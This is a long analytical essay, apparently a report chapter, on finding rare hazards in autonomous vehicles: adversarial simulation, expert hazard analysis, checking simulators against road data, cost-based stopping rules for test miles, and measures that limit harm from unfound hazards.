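In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) estimated the probability of a rare failure in stages. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be broken into four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The software keeps the tenth of the runs that came closest to a collision, varies them slightly, keeps the closest tenth of the new runs, and repeats the process. Using this method and a learned sampler, they needed about a hundredth as many simulations as plain sampling would have to assess OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, where a failure meant a collision or coming within a tenth of a second of one.

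One failure shows why it helps to test the whole system. When direct sunlight blinded the camera, the perception software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software did not respond cautiously enough to this uncertainty, and OpenPilot accelerated into the other car. Norden and colleagues point out that nobody could have found this failure by examining either part alone. Their simulator did not include radar, which most cars with OpenPilot have, so some of the simulated crashes might not happen on the road.

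### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Multipliers rose sharply when researchers began to train the surrounding traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), using reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their simulated drivers behave normally nearly all the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous move. The software learns nothing about crashes from the uneventful moments that make up most driving, so the researchers discarded them, which in one experiment removed 99.3% of all time steps.

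On a simulated two-lane motorway, the tested car crashed about once per 1.6 million miles in normal traffic and about once per 77 miles in the trained traffic, so crashes as a whole were roughly 20,000 times as frequent. The number of tests needed fell by a smaller factor, about 2,100. Estimating the normal crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in normal traffic and 91,000 in trained traffic. The crashes carried very unequal weights, so many of them added little to the estimate.

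The larger figure is useful for finding hazards only if the extra crashes have many different causes. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran into this problem with a commercial truck. They worked with Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks, and simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of one. The search could add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs, but the same errors made a simple driver model from academic research crash in 40% of runs, which is a good reason to distrust speed-ups measured on such models.

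Reinforcement learning made the truck collide in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into samples of a desired kind, did so in 3.1% of 300 runs. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 ordinary runs, which puts its ordinary collision rate below 0.15% at 95% confidence. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the collision rate by a factor of at least about 630, and the diffusion model by at least about 20.

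The diffusion model had the lower multiplier but was probably more useful than reinforcement learning, which kept producing much the same pattern of errors. Warner and colleagues sorted those patterns into three clusters, so some 284 collisions amount to perhaps three hazards, or even one. The errors were also extremely improbable. The logarithm of their probability averaged −2,870, against −1,491 for the diffusion model, a gap so large that a truck with the assumed sensors would practically never meet them. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely as those in ordinary random runs. They caused nine collisions, at about 52 cents of rented computing each. Four were physically unavoidable and five were failures of the truck's planning software. Those five are a real result, since plain simulation had found nothing, but they all come from one manoeuvre and one type of sensor error.

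Adversarial search often produces collisions that the tested car could not have avoided. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue that most methods of this kind ignore what the car can physically do, and so reject cars for these crashes. They also found that most of the eight open-source driving systems they tested could pass a hard test but fail an easier version of it, contrary to what testers tend to assume. A search that goes straight to the most extreme version of a scene can therefore miss a hazard in a milder one.

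The scoring method also matters, because an algorithm rewarded only for finding crashes may keep returning to the same weakness. *A Systematic Approach for Creation of SOTIF's Unknown Unsafe Scenarios* (Singh, van Hassel and colleagues, 2024) scores scenarios at an intersection by how dangerous and how unexpected they are, then multiplies this score by their probability. This rightly steers the search towards hazards that are both unfamiliar and likely. However, the measure of unexpectedness is proprietary, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

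### Search by analysis

A hazard that occurs once per 100 billion miles may be no harder to think of than one that occurs every day. Analysis can identify a hazard before it happens, so the multiplier does not apply. This makes analysis most attractive when the tail is heavy.

ISO 21448 offers several ways to look for hazards. A cause tree starts from a dangerous behaviour and works backwards. For example, a car did not brake for a pedestrian because its planning software received no report of one. The perception software had mistaken the person for a sign because the person wore a yellow raincoat. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the commands that control the car. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary or badly timed. The standard also lists factors in a driving scene to prompt the experts, though the list is not meant to be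 complete.

The last step of the tree is difficult because experts can write "yellow raincoat" there only if they already have some reason to suspect it. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) use recorded data to show experts where their list is incomplete. They tried this on a lidar system, which measures distances with laser pulses and sometimes misses a vehicle.

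Experts first drew a diagram of what they thought caused the misses. Weather affects the road surface and the light, which affect reflections, and reflections can hide a vehicle. An obstruction or the edge of the sensor's view can also hide one. The researchers then used 80% of the data to calculate how often the lidar missed a vehicle under each combination of causes. The diagram and these probabilities together form a Bayesian network. Software searched the remaining data for scenes that contained more improbable results than chance would explain. For example, if the lidar misses a clearly visible car only 1% of the time, a scene in which it misses several such cars is worth examining.

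The software flagged fewer than 4% of the test scenes on average, so the experts had far fewer scenes to view. In the run they examined for missed vehicles, they looked at 62 flagged scenes and saw a possible new triggering condition in 33. They named dense traffic and the size of the vehicle 20 times each, and cars loaded on a trailer 5 times. Eight times they suspected a mistake in the data's labels. Adding traffic density to the diagram reduced the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, so they accepted it as a cause. They rejected whether a vehicle was parked, stopped or moving, because adding it increased the number by 29%.

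Dense traffic is a familiar condition. Cars on a trailer are much closer to what this kind of search is meant to find, but the researchers could not test them because the data had no labels for trailers. More labelling would make it possible to test trailers, but not a condition that appears only once in the recordings, because a statistical test needs repeated examples. The software can still draw an expert's attention to such a scene, but the expert must assess it without a statistical test. Adee and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram might be incomplete even after many rounds.

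### What a simulator can and cannot express

An expert's imagination also limits simulation, though less directly. Developers choose which objects can appear in the simulator, how they move and how they look to the sensors, or take all this from recordings. Simulation cannot find a hazard outside that range, so the multiplier for that hazard is zero. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search algorithm can make up for unrealistic images or unrealistic human behaviour.

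A simulator can reveal hazards its makers did not foresee, because they have to supply only the events that might lead to them. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which testers define adverse events, such as a pedestrian running across against a red light, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. Sun, Yan and colleagues used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. In one run a car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked to a complete stop. Once the other car had gone, Autoware moved off so slowly that the driver behind ran into it. Aggressive cut-ins and inattentive drivers are ordinary events for testers to include. The weakness was Autoware's hesitant restart after an emergency stop, which testers did not have to add to the simulator because it was part of Autoware's own behaviour.

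This reply is strong for hazards that arise from how a car decides and moves, because a computer can try far more combinations of ordinary ingredients than a test fleet can. It is weak for hazards of perception. Sun and colleagues estimated Autoware's crash rate by giving its planning software the true positions of all surrounding objects. They found about one crash per 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the test did not use the cameras, so glare, odd clothing or a car on a trailer could not have caused any of the crashes.

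Simulated camera images help only if they are accurate in the details that matter. A programmer who didn't know that reflective strips can keep automatic braking from detecting a pedestrian would probably not have reproduced that effect in a simulation.

Driving companies now hope to widen the range of simulated scenes with generative world models, networks that learn from video how scenes look and change and then produce new ones. Waymo (2026) announced such a model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, whereas most simulators of this type have learned only from a company's own road recordings. Engineers can describe a scene in words, and the model generates camera images and lidar readings of it. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded street with floating furniture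 and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

This weakens the objection. The simulator can include an elephant even if the fleet has never met one. Somebody still has to think of the elephant, but that may matter less than it seems, since nobody knows how the car will react until it has driven through the scene. The accuracy of the generated sensor readings is a bigger worry. If the fleet has never recorded an elephant with lidar, engineers have no recording of their own to compare with the simulated one, so the model is hardest to check in the unrecorded scenes that make it attractive. Waymo says that its car drives billions of virtual miles, but the announcement gives no figures for how many weaknesses the model has exposed or how closely the car's behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour on the road. Sun and colleagues say that in earlier world models, road users' behaviour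 and the physics become less plausible as a simulation goes on. Waymo reports that a more efficient version of its model can sustain longer scenes.

A developer can partly settle the argument by measuring how much of the unfound risk a simulator can reproduce. Since singletons stand in for unfound hazards, the share of them that the simulator reproduces estimates this figure. In the earlier example, engineers would recreate each of the 25 singleton scenes in the simulator as it was before the fleet met that hazard. If the car fails in the same way in 15 of them, the simulator can reproduce about 60% of the unfound risk, with a 95% range from 39% to 79%. Even an unlimited search in simulation would then reduce the rate of new hazards only from one per 400,000 miles to one per million. A real search would do worse, because engineers would not know which scenes to recreate. If all 25 scenes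 reproduced the failure, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the simulator can reproduce at least 89% of the unfound risk.

### Checking simulated failure rates against the road

A simulator may be able to express a hazard and still make the car fail too often or too seldom. Zhao and colleagues propose a check on this, which they call risk estimation fidelity. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable chance of error α. If θ_s is the failure probability estimated from simulation and θ_r the one estimated from road tests, the simulator passes when

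Pr(|θ_s − θ_r| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

Their invented example counts near misses as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable scenarios in simulation (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that the true rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The estimates differ by 1.15 points, but chance gives the road estimate a typical error of 0.81 points and the simulated one 0.33 points, which combine to 0.88 points. Allowing for that error, the probability that the true rates are within 2 points of each other is about 83%, so the simulator fails.

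Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000, with 102 near misses, raises the probability to only 91%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios. In the example, the engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and narrowly passes.

Approving the simulator gains the developer surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues consider 50,000 runs in the approved simulator, 1,415 of which produce near misses. After adding the tolerance of 2 points on either side, they can say with 90% confidence that the true road rate lies between about 0.7% and 5.0%. The same approximation, applied to the original 500 road scenarios, already puts the rate between 2.1% and 4.7% at the same confidence, so the simulation has not improved the estimate. A tighter tolerance would make the simulated runs more informative, but it would require more road tests.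 If failures occur once per million scenarios and the tolerance is equally small, even a perfect simulator would need to be compared with roughly four million road scenarios. That helps to explain why the Darmstadt review expected scenario-based testing to keep needing road data.

The check also compares only totals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that road tests and simulation can agree on the rate while revealing very different failures. A simulator would still pass if it added ten false near misses in cut-ins and left out ten real ones involving pedestrians who are hard to see. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better version of the check should treat a missed hazard as worse than a false alarm. A developer could also compare each kind of failure separately, but only for kinds that have already occurred in the road tests.

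## Costing the search and deciding when to stop

Every way of searching costs money, and the remaining hazards get rarer as the search goes on, so a developer needs a rule for deciding when another mile of testing is no longer worth what it costs.

### The stopping rule

After m test miles, one more mile lowers the expected unfound rate by

Σ L_i² e^(−L_i m)

Each hazard's rate is squared because it matters twice. The chance that the next mile reveals hazard i is L_i e^(−L_i m), and its repair then prevents L_i surprises per mile. Suppose the fleet will drive M miles after release, an average surprise does harm worth H dollars, and a test mile costs c dollars. The search is worth continuing while

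H × M × Σ L_i² e^(−L_i m) > c

A hazard that is a thousand times rarer than another adds a millionth as much to the sum, so a thousand of the rarer hazards together add only a thousandth as much as the more common one.

Koopman's two cases show how this affects the cost. This illustration assumes 300 million test miles at $2 each and 10 billion miles driven after release. It also assumes that one surprise in 100 is fatal and that every repair works.

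| | Few-hazards case | Many-hazards case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the search | $600 million | $600 million |
| Later deaths without a search | 100 | 100 |
| Deaths the search prevents | 95 | 0.3 |
| Average cost per death prevented | $6.3 million | $2.0 billion |
| Cost per death prevented, first mile | $2.0 million | $2.0 billion |
| Cost per death prevented, last mile | $40 million | $2.0 billion |

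American regulators compare such costs with the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, kept up to date) gives this as the current official figure for analyses with 2025 as the base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

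By that standard, the search as a whole is well worth its cost in the few-hazards case and about 140 times too expensive in the many-hazards case. Even in the few-hazards case, the developer should have stopped after 196 million miles, when the cost of preventing each additional death passes $14.2 million. The last 104 million miles prevent only nine deaths, at about $23 million each.

Counting only deaths undervalues the search, since surprises also injure people and damage cars. If one surprise in 100 is fatal, deaths alone put H at $142,000. If injuries and damage doubled H, the search would be worth its cost for 265 million miles in the few-hazards case. In the many-hazards case, it would still cost about 70 times what it is worth.

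The rule is for deciding when to stop searching, not whether to release the car. Further searching can cost more than it is worth even when the car's risk still exceeds the acceptance criterion. The developer then has to reduce the risk in some other way or keep the car off the road.

### Which inputs change the verdict

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the value of a life at $14.2 million. One row uses 3.2 trillion miles, roughly the distance all American vehicles drive in a year.

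| Change | Few hazards: search pays for | Many hazards: search pays for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 196 million miles | No miles |
| $0.20 per test mile | 426 million | No miles |
| $20 per test mile | No miles | No miles |
| 1 billion later miles | No miles | No miles |
| 100 billion later miles | 426 million | No miles |
| 3.2 trillion later miles | 773 million | 82 billion |
| Search 300 times faster | 2.6 million | 252 million |
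| Search 10,000 times faster | 0.1 million | 43 million |

In the few-hazards case, the verdict is fairly easy to overturn, because it changes if a test mile costs more than $14.20 or if the fleet will drive less than 1.4 billion miles. Waymo's driverless cars had passed 300 million miles in total by October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*), so 1.4 billion miles is more than four times their total distance to that point.

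In the many-hazards case, the search starts to pay only if a mile costs less than 1.4 cents, the fleet will drive more than 1.4 trillion miles, or the search is at least 141 times faster than ordinary driving. Even if every surprise killed someone, each death prevented would cost $20 million. A national fleet would justify 82 billion test miles, but a thousand test cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need about 370 years to drive them. Before release, a developer could plausibly speed up the search, but not lower the cost per mile or enlarge the fleet.

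Researchers report speed-ups of the necessary size. Zhao and Peng's *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) reports that test miles can be cut by a factor of 300 to 100,000. Mcity's *New virtual testing environment breaks the ‘curse of rarity’* (2023) reports a cut of 99.99%, or a factor of 10,000. Both come from the University of Michigan centre that developed the methods, and both describe how quickly a car can be assessed, not how many of its hazards the search can reach. In the many-hazards case, a search that is 300 times faster but can reach only 60% of the hazards stops being worth its cost after 82 million miles and prevents 13 deaths, compared with 53 if it could reach them all.

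### Reading the value of the next mile from the test record

The test record gives an estimate of this sum, as it does of the unfound rate. A hazard with rate L has a probability of (Lm)²/2 × e^(−Lm) of turning up exactly twice in m miles. Added up over all hazards, that is m²/2 times the slope. If f₂ hazards have turned up exactly twice, then

Σ L_i² e^(−L_i m) ≈ 2f₂ / m²

The example in the section on test records had 8 such hazards after 10 million miles. With 10 billion later miles and a cost of $142,000 per surprise, the next test mile is worth about $227, so the developer should certainly keep driving at $2 a mile. If that record's power-law exponent of 0.625 held, each test mile would be worth more than it costs until about 210 million miles. The fleet would then still meet a new hazard every 1.3 million miles.

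A lack of hazards met exactly twice can also show that a search is hopeless. If a record contains no such hazards, their expected number is below 3 at 95% confidence, and the slope is below 6/m². With the same inputs, the value of the next mile falls below $2 once the fleet has driven 65 million miles without one. By then it has logged about 65 surprises in either of Koopman's cases. About 11 hazards should have turned up exactly twice in the few-hazards case, and almost certainly none in the many-hazards case. The developer can therefore abandon a hopeless search after spending about $130 million, provided the log still records repeats of hazards engineers have already repaired.

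### What a mile costs

The minimum cost of a supervised mile is the operator's wage. ZipRecruiter's *Autonomous Vehicle Operator Transdev* (2026) gives an average of $23.91 an hour for operators at Transdev, a company that supplies drivers for test vehicles. Transdev has advertised $29 to $35 an hour for people who work alone or with a co-driver, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Operator* (2025) offered starting pay of $28 an hour in Los Angeles to test cars for Waymo. At 25 miles per hour, one operator on the average wage costs 96 cents a mile, and two on $35 an hour cost $2.80. The car, its sensors, insurance, data storage and the engineers who study the recordings add to this, so the full cost is probably more than $2 a mile.

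Simulated miles are harder to price. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) calls simulated tests significantly cheaper than real ones. The truck simulations by Warner and colleagues found nine collisions in 300 runs, at 52 cents per collision, which gives a rough price of about 1.6 cents a run. If a run covered a tenth of a mile, a simulated mile would cost 16 cents, and a speed-up of 11 would make the search worth its cost in the many-hazards case. This estimate leaves out the cost of building the simulator and checking it against the road, which may be most of the total.

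Repairs cost money too. With 10 billion later miles, repairing one hazard in the few-hazards case prevents one death on average and is worth $14.2 million. In the many-hazards case, it prevents a thousandth of a death on average and is worth $14,200, which might pay an engineer for a few weeks. By this arithmetic, a developer in the many-hazards case should leave many of the hazards it finds unrepaired, unless one repair fixes a whole group of related hazards. I doubt that any company could defend this choice in court after a death. The developer also could not tell from a single event that it was in the many-hazards case, because a hazard met once may be a common one that happened to turn up late.

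### What the programmes spent

Whole programmes have cost far more than $600 million. General Motors bought control of Cruise, a driverless taxi developer, in 2016. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that Cruise then ran up more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million of revenue. When GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, it expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

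Argo AI closed in 2022 without reaching that scale. It had received about $1 billion from Ford and $2.6 billion from Volkswagen, according to IoT World Today's *Ford, VW End Self-Driving Operations, Argo Closed*. Of Volkswagen's share, $1.6 billion was an existing business that Volkswagen folded into Argo (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Its managers expected a return to take more than five years and billions more in investment.

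Waymo has kept going and still costs a great deal after deployment. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

Only part of this money paid for finding hazards, because the programmes also designed sensors, wrote software, bought cars and ran taxi services. The totals are therefore a generous upper limit on a search budget. If Cruise had spent $10 billion on nothing but test miles at $2 each, it would have driven 5 billion miles, many times more than the few-hazards case needs. In the many-hazards case, those miles would have raised the distance between surprises from 1.00 million miles to 1.05 million. *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric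 vehicle goals* (Covering Companies, 2022) quotes Ford's chief executive citing an estimate that the whole industry had invested more than $100 billion. At $2 a mile, $100 billion would buy 50 billion miles and reduce the rate of surprises in the many-hazards case by 39%.

Koopman wrote in 2026 that companies had spent a few tens of billions of dollars before they realised there were too many edge cases to catch them all. He takes this as a sign that the tail is heavy. The spending is weak evidence of that, since a programme can also run out of money because its sensors are expensive or its known problems are hard to fix. When GM stopped funding its robotaxi programme, it blamed the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition.

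### What pays for a company and what pays for society

A company doing this calculation would count its own costs. Its H would be the compensation, insurance and lost business that follow a surprise, which leaves out some of the harm. If the company bears half the harm in the few-hazards case, it will stop searching after 127 million miles instead of 196 million, and about 14 more people will die. If it bears less than a seventh, it will not start searching. A start-up that would go bankrupt after one large court award has little reason to care about harm beyond that amount.

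A crash can also cost a company much more than it costs society. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. California suspended the company's driverless licence, its leaders left and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The damage to the business far exceeded $14.2 million, though part of it came from the allegation that Cruise had hidden details of the crash. Penalties like these push a developer towards preventing the events that would attract the worst publicity, even though the stopping rule gives those events no extra weight.

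Delay is often the largest private cost. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take about 16 months to cover 300 million miles. A company that lost money as fast as Other Bets did in the third quarter would lose roughly $11 billion in that time, or $37 per test mile. Some of those losses would occur anyway, since Waymo already runs a service and is paying to expand it. But if even half of them came from waiting, each mile would cost more than $14.20, the most a mile can cost before the search stops paying in the few-hazards case. A larger test fleet would shorten the wait, which may save the company more money than lowering the cost of each mile.

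The sum over all deaths also leaves out who dies. Koopman imagines a city where affluent, paying robotaxi passengers face no risk while the danger to pedestrians triples. Total deaths might still fall, but the pedestrians would not have agreed to the added danger. The stopping rule can work within his limits for each group if the developer runs it separately for pedestrians, with their own hazards and H. Koopman accepts that money sets some limit on safety, because if nobody could afford a very safe car, everyone would have to walk.

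The search also puts people on the test routes at risk. In the many-hazards case, the fleet meets about 300 surprises in 300 million test miles. If the supervising drivers fail to prevent harm in one surprise out of ten, the expected number of deaths from the search is 0.3, the same number it later saves. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that a test car killed somebody in 2018, much earlier than one would expect from human death rates.

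### Whether waiting costs lives

Besides costing money, the search can delay a car that would save lives. The best-known form of this argument is RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two futures for American roads. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but by 2070 the cars have saved only 580,000 lives.

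Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios, varying how fast people bought the cars, how fast the cars improved and how much people drove. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every one of them. In the short term it did so in nearly all conditions, according to the passages that Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes. Kalra herself thought the right moment was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. (RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the work.)

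The argument still appeals to people. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* gives a common reply, that safer trips need not mean fewer deaths. If cars that are 10% safer led people to travel 11% further, the gain would disappear. This objection is weaker against Kalra and Groves than against the neurosurgeon, because they let the amount of driving vary.

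A more serious reply is that developers may not know how safe a car is when they release it. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* points out that Kalra and Groves assumed the car's safety was perfectly characterised when it went on sale. Kalra also admitted that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car reached a given level of safety. At the 2025 death rate, a fleet that really was 10% safer would need to drive about 25 billion miles to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it was safer at all. Koopman and Widen add that the apparent gain might come entirely from automatic emergency braking, which new cars have and many old ones lack, while the automated driver made driving more dangerous. The choice of roads matters even more, because by their figures the death rate on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest.

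Koopman and Widen also object that early release may transfer risk from future road users to present ones, and that one should discount distant benefits that may never arrive. This objection is strong when a car is worse than human drivers and is released in the hope that it will learn. It is much weaker when the car is already 10% safer, because such a car saves lives from the first year.

The stopping rule and RAND's argument are more compatible than the dispute suggests. With the illustrative inputs, both of Koopman's vehicles start with one death per 100 million miles, about 9% below the 2025 American rate of 1.10, so they are almost exactly the cars that Kalra and Groves would release. If each would drive a billion miles a year in place of human drivers, holding one back for the 16 months of the search would result in between one and two additional deaths. In the few-hazards case, the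 search saves 95 lives, so waiting is clearly right. In the many-hazards case, it saves 0.3, so waiting does more harm than good, provided that the 9% difference is real.

The assumption that the cars will improve depends on the tail of rare hazards in the same way. To become 90% safer than human drivers, the car needs about 220 million miles of driving and repair in the few-hazards case, and about 220 billion in the many-hazards case. Regulators who insisted on near-perfection would have to wait a thousand years for a thousand test cars to drive 220 billion miles. A national fleet could cover that distance within weeks, but its engineers would have to notice and repair 89,000 different hazards. Those hazards would kill about 890 people along the way, compared with about 2,400 people killed by human drivers over the same distance.

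## Limiting the harm from hazards nobody has found

When further searching is too expensive, a developer can still reduce the harm from hazards nobody has found. In Koopman's many-hazards case, halving the rate of surprises by driving and fixing the hazards found takes 69 billion miles. A measure that halves the harm from every surprise has the same benefit, and it works even on hazards that nobody will ever identify. However, several of these measures work worst in unfamiliar scenes, where they matter most.

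### Restricting roads, speeds and weather

BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road works only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind it. Motorways have no pedestrian crossings, cycle lanes or left turns across traffic, so hazards that need one of these cannot occur there. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 hazards in the many-hazards case need conditions that the developer excludes, and the others stay as frequent as before. The average distance between surprises then rises from one million miles to five million without any testing.

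Low speed also makes the remaining hazards less harmful. If a car travelling at speed v detects an obstacle d metres ahead, reacts after T seconds and then brakes with deceleration a, it hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(v² − 2a(d − vT))

or stops in time if the expression under the root is negative. The table uses the deceleration in BMW's example, 7 metres per second squared. It assumes that an unfamiliar object delays detection until the car is 30 metres away, and that the car reacts in half a second.

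| Speed | Distance left for braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 22 m | Stops with 2 m to spare |
| 80 km/h | 19 m | Hits at 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 16 m | Hits at 84 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 12 m | Hits at 121 km/h |

Driving more slowly reduces the harm even if the car never detects the object, because an impact at 60 km/h has only about a fifth of the energy of one at 130 km/h.

These benefits depend on the car staying within its domain. It can check its speed and its position on a map, but it must detect most other limits with the same sensors and software that may be at fault. Suppose a car strays outside its domain on 1% of its miles, where the risk is 100 times as high. If it detects nine in ten departures and stops at once, the miles it drives in the undetected ones raise its total risk by about 10%. If it detects only half, they raise it by about 50%.

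Some departures are hard to notice because the training data contain nothing like them. Koopman's example is a road still damp after rain. A car trained only on wet and dry roads may treat it as either. Spilled oil or sand can make a road slippery on a day that meets every condition in the written domain.

The domain can also change. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the people who collected many existing datasets did not foresee electric scooters. A network trained on those datasets would generally classify a scooter rider as a pedestrian. The rider is on a permitted road in permitted weather, so checking whether the car has left its domain would not reveal the problem.

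Restricting the operating domain also makes the product less useful. BMW can accept a narrow domain because a driver can take over when the traffic jam clears, but a driverless taxi has to complete the trip or find somewhere to stop.

### Redundant sensors

A yellow raincoat that confuses camera software still reflects radar waves and laser pulses. Suppose a car uses its camera, lidar and radar separately to detect pedestrians, and brakes when at least two of them detect one. It can then brake for a child wearing the raincoat even if its makers never thought of raincoats. A false detection by only one sensor will not make it brake.

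Voting can also greatly reduce the testing a developer needs. In an example by Werling and colleagues, testers record 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The testers estimate each sensor's failure probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss the pedestrian. If they miss independently, the probability of this is

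p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testers who recorded only whether the car stopped would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many.

All of this saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues do "in this first analysis" because the sensors work in different ways. The formula uses only each sensor's total misses, so it would give the same result if the second sensor's one miss and one of the third sensor's two misses involved the same pedestrian. The car would then have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times as often as the formula predicts.

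Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that joint failures occur in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 encounters. To show directly that the rate is below 1.1 in 100,000, they would need about 270,000 encounters, which would eliminate the saving in testing.

A novel object could easily make the estimate too low. If one encounter in 10,000 involves something that defeats all three sensors, the failure probability is about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such object.

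Bad weather has a similar effect. Suppose each sensor misses 0.2% of pedestrians, always in heavy rain, which accounts for a tenth of the encounters. If the misses were independent, the vote would fail 1.2 times in 100,000. But each sensor misses 2% of pedestrians in the rain, so the vote fails about 12 times in 100,000. Werling and colleagues add that rain makes the road slippery, so the car needs more room to stop just when it detects obstacles later.

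They recommend splitting the test data by each common cause of failure that engineers can identify, and training the sensors' software on independent datasets. Splitting the data works for a known cause such as rain, but not for one that nobody has identified. They also acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how strongly failures depend on one another when they are so rare.

Extra sensors do little against hazards in prediction and planning. All three sensors could detect the towed vehicle in Waymo's recall, but the software could still predict the wrong path for it.

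BMW's wider framework also depends on a list of hazardous scenarios, so the calculated risk leaves out any scenario missing from the list, however dangerous it is. For each listed scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the chance that it injures someone. In one example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and the simulated chance of injury is 5.6 in 100,000. That is about one injury per 900,000 hours, roughly ten times the example's risk budget, so the engineers would have to add more safety measures.

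### Recognising the unfamiliar

A car can also check for out-of-distribution input, meaning scenes unlike its training data, and slow down or stop when it finds any. One method, PixOOD, divides the camera image into small patches and uses a general-purpose vision network to turn each patch into a list of numbers. It compares these numbers with typical examples of 19 familiar classes, such as roads, cars and vegetation, and flags any patch that fits none of them. Developers therefore don't need pictures of strange objects to train it.

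de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, made the method fast enough for a car. It now processes up to 75 images per second on a small onboard computer, compared with about four before. They measured its accuracy on 1,203 images of small obstacles on the road. With the threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, their best version wrongly flagged 1.81% of other pixels in the road area. Over the whole image, it wrongly flagged 70.49%. The car can ignore everything beyond the road, but it will then get no warning about an unfamiliar object until the object reaches the road. The accuracy figures also come from full-size images, whereas the speed figures come from much smaller ones.

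*OoDDINO* (2025) presents another method for finding unfamiliar objects on roads and reports a score of 98.9% on the RoadAnomaly benchmark, which means that the method ranks an anomalous pixel above an ordinary one 98.9% of the time. The score doesn't show how often a car would stop for no reason, because strange objects are far more common in the benchmark's images than on the road.

To limit needless stops to one per 10,000 miles, a car that averages 25 miles per hour and assesses one scene per second could raise only one false alarm in 400 hours of driving, or about 1.4 million scenes. If real surprises occurred once per million miles, the car would still make 100 needless stops for each real one. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would make 400 needless stops a week.

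An unfamiliar scene is not always dangerous, and a car may miss a half-hidden pedestrian in an ordinary street. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained a monitor to predict when a particular detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision network and rejects an image when the two differ too much. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on familiar images and measured what share of the people in the accepted images the detector found.

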